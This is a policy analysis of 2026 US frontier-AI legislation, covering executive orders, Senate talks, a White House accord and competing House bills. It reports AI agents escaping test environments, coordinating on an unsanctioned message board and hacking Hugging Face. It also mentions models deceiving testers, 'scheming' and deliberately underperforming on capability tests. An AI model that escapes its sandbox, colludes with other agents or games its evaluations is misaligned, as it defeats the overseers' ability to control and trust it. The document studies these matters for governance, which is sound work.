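More than twice as much AI money supported Bores as opposed him, and Lasher had the backing of the retiring congressman and $10 million in spending from another super PAC, backed by Bloomberg. The result therefore doesn't show that the industry bought the election. It also doesn't show that voters rejected AI regulation, because both candidates supported the RAISE Act. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) lists Lasher as a co-sponsor.

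Bores had warned that the spending would deter other legislators, according to Newsday (2026). It could deter them regardless of who won, because few state legislators can count on $19 million from friendly donors if they anger the industry. Illinois still passed its audit law that year.

### The legislators' letter to the companies

In early September 2026, Bores, Wiener and the Illinois law's author, Daniel Didech, asked the leading AI companies to slow down until safety research catches up, and to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Gounardes and the Illinois senator Mary Edly-Allen also signed the request. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the California State Senate, links the request to new reports on the Hugging Face attack and to GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical"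 threshold for hacking ability.

Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), who wrote the country's strictest AI laws, said that the agreement was no replacement for government action, but that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could currently act. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets an official order a slowdown, so the legislators had to ask for one. By 16 September, Amodei and Altman had both agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

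Companies can agree in public about slowing down more easily than they can make a pact to do it. Competitors who jointly limit their output risk breaking antitrust law, and each company would gain by continuing while the others paused. The state laws could weaken that incentive a little. If a company wrote its promise to slow down into its published safety framework, California could fine it for breaking the promise, and from January 2027 so could New York. But both laws would also let the company revise the framework to remove the promise.

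## Washington after the Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Within a week, news leaked that senators were discussing a power to block dangerous models, and within a month six companies signed a safety accord at the White House. But by early December, Congress had passed no law on frontier models, and all the companies' promises to the federal government were voluntary.

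### What Washington was already doing

Federal officials had begun to worry about frontier models in April, when Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Their worry had little to do with extinction. The announcement helped persuade the White House to reverse course and support some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

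President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a system of pre-release testing within 60 days. It works as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, on the basis of classified tests of hacking ability, which models are "covered frontier models".
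2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building belongs in this group.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure against attack.

Developers can decline to take part at any step. The order also states that the relevant section does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The order mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, the system would miss a model that could help design a pathogen but had little hacking ability. CAISI also tests models for biological and chemical risks, but under separate agreements that are also voluntary (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

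In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. PBS News reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. The executive order could have done little to prevent this, because it applies shortly before a release and the agents escaped during a company's own tests.

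Some members of Congress wanted stricter rules well before the resignation. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, proposed a bill that would require government testing of the most advanced models before deployment but leave incident reporting voluntary. He had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). On 4 August, three days after the deadline for the testing system, he and four Democratic colleagues demanded answers about how the system worked. They complained of opaque standards and haphazard responses to new models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

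### Coxon's post and Hubinger's estimate

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his post on X, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure of the race, though he did not call it fake.

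Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade, according to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Axios reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

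Coxon named a date without giving a probability. Hubinger's estimate was 10 percent over a longer period. If that risk were spread evenly over ten years, about 4.3 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Reuters and Semafor quoted Coxon's sentence in their reports on the reaction in Congress but left out Hubinger's number. Lawmakers who followed the story through these reports saw Coxon's deadline without any estimate of its likelihood.

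Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. This time the audience was larger and the political climate was different. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within two days. Some readers suspected Anthropic of using fear to market its products, weeks before it planned to sell shares to the public. That is a poor explanation for Coxon's post, because he was leaving the industry altogether.

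Anthropic's leaked prospectus for the share sale also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves against lawsuits, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. But it made the fear harder to dismiss as one disaffected employee's opinion.

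The heads of the largest companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell worldwide on Monday 14 September. By the middle of that week, both Amodei and Altman had called for a slowdown. Politicians who had treated extinction as an activists' concern now had to respond to the industry.

### The Senate talks

John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were already preparing the main Senate bill with Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee. They were building on an earlier bill that a committee had approved in the previous Congress. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning "jolted" some lawmakers awake. Her sources considered the Thune-Klobuchar bill the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

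The senators published no text, but aides and lobbyists described a draft to Reuters on 11 September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

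Three days later, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) added that the commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable".

This draft was much closer to SB 1047 than to the milder laws that California and New York eventually passed. The power to block releases would have let the government overrule a company's judgment of a model without requiring a licence for every model.

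The strength of the power would have depended on the role of the courts, which the senators had not settled. If the government needed a court order first, a company could release its model while the judge was still considering the case. If the company had to sue to lift a block, the model would stay off the market in the meantime. A delay of a few days could make a block ineffective against a model that can copy itself.

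A power over releases would also have come too late for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the agents attacked during a test. The duty of care might have applied to such tests, but only if the final text covered models not yet offered to customers.

Cruz described the bill as a response to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". That description left out both the self-improving superintelligence that Coxon had warned about and the hacking involved in the summer's incidents. Cruz may have focused on weapons because they are easier to explain to sceptical Republicans. But a law limited to those threats would not have addressed loss of control, the main concern of the people whose warnings had built support for the bill. In the statements that Reuters and Semafor reported, Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune did not cite a probability of extinction.

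The senators also disagreed about state laws and about who should test the models. Part of the draft would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak, and wanted independent testing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected Trump's claim that the danger was a "hoax", but thought the industry should first work out how to regulate itself and Congress could then write some of the results into law.

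A duty of care combined with a power to block releases would have been stricter than the state laws it replaced, so preemption is easier to defend here than in the White House's March framework. But if the duty was vague and a reluctant administration never enforced it, the country could have had less protection than before.

On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals, including Alex Bores, wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, they said that the most advanced systems posed "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Their minimum demands were:

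- binding safety standards set by the government and not by the companies;
- mandatory, independent evaluation of models, including before a company uses them internally;
- a federal minimum that lets states add stricter rules.

The reported draft might have met part of the first demand, but it contradicted the third. The signatories included consumer groups, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so the demands had support beyond the organisations that specialise in extinction risk. But the signatories asked for regulation, not a pause or a ban.

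Republican leaders showed little interest in passing anything. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and suggested that he would not sign new rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that concerns about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that companies could "self-police", and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. The Senate draft, as Reuters described it, did not contain a moratorium. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

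John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no solution that would reach a vote in the short time available. Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon's post.

By 29 September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). He called this frustrating. He had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

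Cruz then blocked another of Warner's bills, which would have created an AI Safety Board and provided for access to advanced models 45 days before release. The Senate can pass a bill without a recorded vote if nobody objects, but a single senator can stop it. Senators often object to passing disputed bills this way because it allows no amendments, so Cruz's objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. His objection ended the last visible attempt to pass a frontier safety law before the election. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that Warner had promised to keep trying.

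### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day senators admitted their talks had stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Johnson also attended and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

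*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an outside auditor should check them again. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

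On paper, the accord goes further than California or New York law, neither of which includes an outside audit. Because the first layer covers training, the accord also applies to models that a company has not released. But it creates no legal duty, and although it mentions possible future laws or regulations, it does not commit anyone to support them. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

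Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked Congress to write the new term into law. The term now covers both today's chatbots and the far more capable systems that Coxon and Hubinger fear. If Congress adopted it, a bill to restrict superintelligence would have to define the word especially carefully.

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to oversee the government's response (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. It commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Stan, 2026,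 *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The last topic could include loss of control. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

The Force's leaders also warned companies that late reports of incidents "will not be tolerated", and Emil Michael, a defence under-secretary, began planning a reporting system. The system could give officials the early warnings that the state laws may not provide. Its value will depend on whether companies report incidents that outsiders would never have discovered.

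Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, he compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the American brokerage industry's own regulator, which Clayton oversaw when he led the Securities and Exchange Commission. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust six companies that define safety for themselves, and he wants outside groups to advise them. An AI version would also lack the financial body's legal backing. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join that body, so a firm that ignores its rules can lose its business.

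The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the Force agreed a timetable with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
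| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic company standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the deadline for finishing the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also sets its own standards, so an auditor could approve a company that meets very weak ones.

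### What the government can do if a company refuses

A company that declines to show the government a new model breaks no federal rule, and the same is true of one that never hires an auditor. The main measures in force or under way differ mostly in what follows a refusal:

| Measure | Binding on companies? | Consequence of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under Executive Order 14409 | No | None in the order |
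| White House accord and its deadlines | No | None in the accord |
| Incident reports to the Super Intelligence Force | No | A warning, with no stated penalty |
| Federal laws against hacking and fraud | Yes | Prosecution, if the government can prove a crime |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

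Trump argued that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Executive Order 14409 does tell the attorney general to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer. This works well against a criminal who directs an AI agent at a bank, but it is much less useful when agents escape from a test, because the main federal hacking law generally requires a person to have gained access knowingly or intentionally. Prosecutors would have trouble showing that a company intended an attack it had tried to prevent.

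Officials can also put pressure on a company by criticising it in public or no longer buying its products. The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against deceptive business practices, might sue a company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it. None of these measures gives officials clear power to keep a dangerous model off the market or to stop a company from using one internally.

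The voluntary system still has advantages. The White House could set it up within weeks, and companies may share more with officials who cannot fine them. It also suits a government that does not yet know which standards work. But a company is most likely to refuse when the stakes are highest, for example if it believes a rival is about to overtake it. Coxon's complaint was that competition overwhelms good intentions, and the accord does not change the incentive to compete.

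### The warning, the incidents and the election

The federal proposals did not start with Coxon's post. Executive Order 14409 followed the alarm over Mythos, Warner proposed mandatory testing seven weeks before the resignation, and Thune and Klobuchar's bill had a predecessor in the last Congress. The duty of care and the power to block models became public three days after the post. Senators could hardly have drafted and circulated both in three days, so at least some of the work probably began earlier.

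The warning's clearest effect was to draw attention. Reuters and Semafor both linked the new alarm in Congress to Coxon, and Trump and Johnson each felt obliged to deny that AI was about to destroy humanity. Johnson announced the White House meeting on 15 September, a week after the post and a day after the fall in share prices. The warning and the company leaders' calls to slow down probably made the meeting happen sooner, although neither Trump nor Johnson accepted the warning.

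The incidents had more influence on the accord's terms. Mascellino notes that its clause on models that hack into other systems followed disclosures by three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Basu describes the whole agreement as Washington's response to a series of safety failures. It is easier to write a rule about escaped agents than about a 10 percent chance of extinction, because a company can monitor for escapes and an auditor can check whether the monitoring works.

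The signatories of the coalition letter gave both reasons, saying that the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" together required a strong response. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, gave a third reason when he explained why the company wanted federal regulation. He pointed to "a new chapter in AI capabilities" and cited OpenAI's own models and research. These statements cannot show how much each cause contributed, because people seldom know exactly what changed their minds and lobbyists choose the reasons that will persuade others. The incidents probably also made the warning more credible, since a similar post in 2024 would have had no attack on Hugging Face to support it.

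In September, the approaching midterms mostly made legislation less likely. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, wrote on 16 September that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut". Yet the prospect of a new majority may have encouraged the companies to sign the accord. Gold (2026), in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington*, reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. A working voluntary system would give them an argument against stricter laws, though none of them has publicly given this as a reason for signing.

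### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI had decided few votes except in some local races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Cruz will lose his committee chairmanship. Cantwell, who wants stricter federal standards and independent tests, would by custom be next in line.

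President Trump remains the main obstacle to a binding law, even with a Democratic majority. Unless he changes his mind, supporters would need many Republican votes to override his veto. A serious incident during the winter could bring them those votes, as could evidence that companies had broken the promises they made in the accord.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, including those to test or license advanced models and the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the committees will have to start over.

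## Federal bills to test or license advanced models

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended creating an agency to license powerful AI models. He was testifying to a Senate subcommittee led by Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. Interest in licensing then faded. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation, while support grew for the milder idea of published safety frameworks. By December 2026, Congress had licensing proposals before it again. Three new proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, and one of them would require approval before any advanced model's release.

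### Two earlier bills

Mitt Romney, a Republican senator from Utah, and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act in December 2024. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to guard against biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks that AI makes easier. One section of the bill covers oversight of frontier models, advanced chips and "infrastructure-as-a-service", meaning rented computing power. Records of chip sales and large rentals could help officials find a developer who has not come forward. The bill lapsed about two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended and Romney retired.

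Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, the week Newsom signed SB 53. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as SB 53. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, their developers would have to submit them to a new Department of Energy evaluation programme before putting them on the market. The department runs supercomputers and the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience with tests whose results must stay secret.

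The bill also defines artificial superintelligence. A system qualifies if it has three features, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- it can work by itself for long periods, in open-ended settings, towards broad goals;
- it matches or exceeds human performance in most domains;
- it may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could escape human control, with unprecedented risks to humanity.

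The second condition is weaker than the usual meaning of the word, since a system only has to match people, not far exceed them. The third makes danger part of the definition, so a highly capable system that could not alter itself would not count. The definition affects what the department has to study, but whether a company must take part depends on training compute.

According to the cybersecurity company ObjectSecurity, the tests would include attacks by expert "red teams", and the department would report on risks such as loss of control and use by hostile states. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. But the bill makes only participation, not a good result, a condition of release, so a developer whose model deceived its testers would still have complied.

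The bill leaves stricter rules to a later Congress. Within about a year, the energy secretary would have to submit a plan, based on the test results, for permanent oversight. In the U.S. Senate text, the plan must analyse behaviours such as self-replication, automated AI development and "scheming", in which a model hides its real aims. It must also recommend standards, certification and licensing requirements, and propose continuous monitoring of AI hardware. If superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to develop options to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation.

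Unlike the Californian and New York laws, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses the risk of human extinction in its operative text. It would require the department to help Congress determine whether AI could become superintelligent, exceed human control or threaten humanity's existence. The department could investigate these dangers without an agreed probability, so the requirement is a sensible response to estimates as uncertain as those in Grace's survey. But the investigation would cover only the systems companies submit, and a company would normally submit a system when it was almost ready to sell.

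### From one FRONTIER Act to three proposals

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the frontier safety part of their June draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists four cosponsors from both parties and expresses surprise that the step took only seven weeks. The bill appears to be still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page.

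The July version covered any company that had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The strictest duties depended on how much a company and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Unlike SB 53's revenue threshold, this spending test would also cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence if it spent enough.

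All covered developers would have had to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical incidents. Large developers would also have needed an outside body to certify that they followed their chosen safety framework. A licensed "independent verification organisation" would have judged whether the very largest developers' safety practices were adequate, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could have suspended its development or release.

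In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it has also lost its Republican co-author, although Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte.

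Two rival proposals followed within weeks. Democrats Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals in the newsletter Transformer.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
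|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Schiff |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| What can stop a release | A government order | Failure to meet federal standards, or a government order | Lack of government approval |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

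In a September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, safety and consumer groups set out their minimum demands. The first was for binding federal safety standards, which the revised FRONTIER Act does not set. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting all the demands. It provides for government standards, tests before internal and external use, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. It also goes further than the demands by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

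If this liability had applied in July, Hugging Face might have had a claim against OpenAI for the agents' attack, even though nobody at OpenAI intended it. Making companies pay for small failures of control would give them a financial reason to prevent the kind that could become large.

### Testing, standards and licensing

Suppose a model can guide a novice through 45 percent of the steps needed to make a dangerous pathogen. Under a pure testing rule, such as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the government learns this number, but the company can still release the model. Under a safety standard with a limit of 40 percent, releasing the model is illegal and punishable. Under a licensing rule, the company cannot release the model until an official has examined the result and approved it.

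Licensing and a power to block releases both let the government refuse a model, but they differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under a blocking power, a company can release a model that officials never examined, whereas under licensing it cannot release the model until they approve it. Licensing is the safer default when a model might cause irreversible harm, though it also delays every harmless model awaiting approval.

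That delay could be long. An agency that needs six weeks for each model and can test two at once completes about 17 tests a year. If five companies each released four models a year, the agency would receive 20, and the queue would grow by about three models a year. Under a blocking rule, the same staff shortage would create a safety problem, because officials would miss models or test them hastily. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal for mandatory assessments, makes a similar point that the requirement would bind only in proportion to CAISI's capacity.

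Supporters of private verifiers think the market can provide that capacity. In the July announcement, reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes the idea, argues that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, would adapt better. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, competition could also work against safety, because lenient verifiers will attract more customers, much as banks once shopped for favourable credit ratings. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that with only about five leading developers, government assessment might be faster and more independent. The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators therefore seem the better choice for now, provided Congress pays enough to recruit them.

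Licensing also carries a political danger, because an administration that can withhold approval can use that power to reward friendly companies and punish critics. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise how the Trump administration already handles new models. Unlike informal pressure, a statute could at least set criteria for refusal and let a company appeal.

Companies have also proposed weaker rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Despite Amodei's 25 percent estimate, his company evidently did not back the strictest bill proposed.

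### One model under each bill

In this hypothetical example, the bill has fully taken effect. One of the largest developers trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in January, lets its own engineers use it from March, and releases it in June.

In January, the company has duties under the FRONTIER Act's July definitions as soon as it starts a training run that will pass 10^26 FLOP. The commerce secretary could suspend the training, but only in an emergency. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could already have limited how fast the company's models improve and required people to supervise the research. The MONITOR Act requires approval to release a model, so it would not by itself prevent the company from training one.

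March is the most important month for loss of control, because the engineers may now ask the model to help design its successor. The SAFE AI Act would require government evaluators to test the model before this happened, and the model would have to meet federal standards. The FRONTIER Act has no such standards. The company would apply its own safety framework and, under the July version, report any critical incident. The MONITOR Act's release licence would still not apply, so the company could use the model on its own research without approval, unless a separate rule required it.

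As of June, the MONITOR Act is the most restrictive bill. An independent organisation would evaluate the model, and the company would have to wait for government approval. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test the model again for public use, and the commerce secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the company would publish its report on the model, a verifier would assess the company's safety practices, and the government would have to intervene to stop the release.

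A release licence is the strictest rule at release but may do nothing before then. A company that kept its most capable model for internal research would never have to apply for one. The SAFE AI Act has a weaker barrier at release but adds one before it, at the stage where most scenarios of runaway self-improvement begin.

Under any of the three bills, the developer would still have to obey California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act throughout.

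### How the sponsors describe the danger

Schiff has used the strongest language. "I've been hearing about the existential threat to humankind for years," he wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), five days after Coxon's resignation. He did not put a number on the threat. He also wanted a law to require independent monitors inside AI companies. His December announcement of the MONITOR Act, as distributed by Targeted News Service, opened more mildly, with "commonsense regulations" for the most dangerous AI development.

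The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act do not mention extinction in their statements announcing the outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer refers to recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings from experts". Jacobs lists threats to public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, and complains that models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy says only that companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

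The July FRONTIER Act also drew on an incident. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, cosponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an advanced system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment. The long title of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) refers only to federal oversight of the development and deployment of frontier AI. The bill's emergency power requires an imminent catastrophic risk, a term that covers extinction without naming it.

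These descriptions suit the coalition each bill needs. Schiff was writing to his own subscribers, while Beyer and Jacobs had to keep a Republican partner and recruit more Republicans. Yet the bill whose sponsors avoid the word "extinction" contains the provision most directly aimed at preventing extinction, the power over the pace of AI research.

### Limits on the pace of AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI development. The first response in Congress was cautious. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, as described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and build their successors, but would not give officials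 power to limit what they found.

The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities might bar a company's next model from scoring more than 20 percent higher than its last one on a set of AI research tasks. This targets the danger directly, but the company would learn the score only after at least some of the training, and it could keep the score down by training the model to do badly on those tasks. A limit on inputs might allow a company to increase its training compute by at most half each year. Officials could check this before training against the number of chips, but the limit would not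 cover improvements in algorithms. At the pace Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a year of these improvements would have the same effect as multiplying the company's compute by 2.8. CAISI would probably need both kinds of limit.

Human oversight is harder to measure. A rule could require a person to approve each experiment, but someone who approves 500 a day provides little oversight. CAISI could instead require approval at each important stage of research, as the draft British ban does. It could adjust that rule as the technology changed more easily than legislators could amend a criminal statute.

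This flexibility could let CAISI do nothing. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act allows CAISI to set limits but does not set any. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary serves a president who has called the alarm about AI a hoax. The Act's effect would also depend heavily on whether officials could reject a limit that a company had made too loose. American limits would not slow a Chinese developer, which is why the employees' statement asked for an international effort.

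### The 18-month delay

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost as soon as it became law, but most of its other measures would take effect 18 months later. If it became law on 1 July 2027, those measures would take effect on 1 January 2029. A model trained in January 2028, used internally in March and released in June would be subject to almost none of them.

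In the 18 months between the law's passage and the start of its duties, an AI ability that doubles every six months would grow eightfold, and one that doubles every four months would grow almost 23-fold. At Epoch AI's rate of algorithmic progress, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP when the law passes would need only about a fifth as much when the duties begin, so a compute threshold that Congress chose in 2027 could be too high by then. If Hubinger's 10 percent estimate is spread evenly over ten years, the risk during the delay is about 1.6 percent. The duties would begin only two years before the end of 2030, by which time Coxon said AI might kill everyone.

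The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators, write standards and arrange secure access to the companies' computers. Badly designed tests could give false reassurance. The European Union took even longer, with enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models starting two years after the AI Act became law. But large developers already publish safety frameworks and report incidents under Californian law, so Congress could apply those duties within weeks and give CAISI more time for the tests.

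An early start for reporting would also make the emergency power more useful. The commerce secretary has to know that a model poses a serious and immediate danger before stopping it. If mandatory tests and incident reports began 18 months after the emergency power took effect, officials would depend until then on what companies and whistleblowers chose to tell them.

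## The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make it a crime for a company to build superintelligence, which the federal bills to test or license models would not forbid. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A group of scientists and public figures had asked for one eleven months earlier.

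### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute released the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, and Bloomberg covered it the same day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The 30-word statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph lists the signatories' concerns, from economic obsolescence to "potential human extinction".

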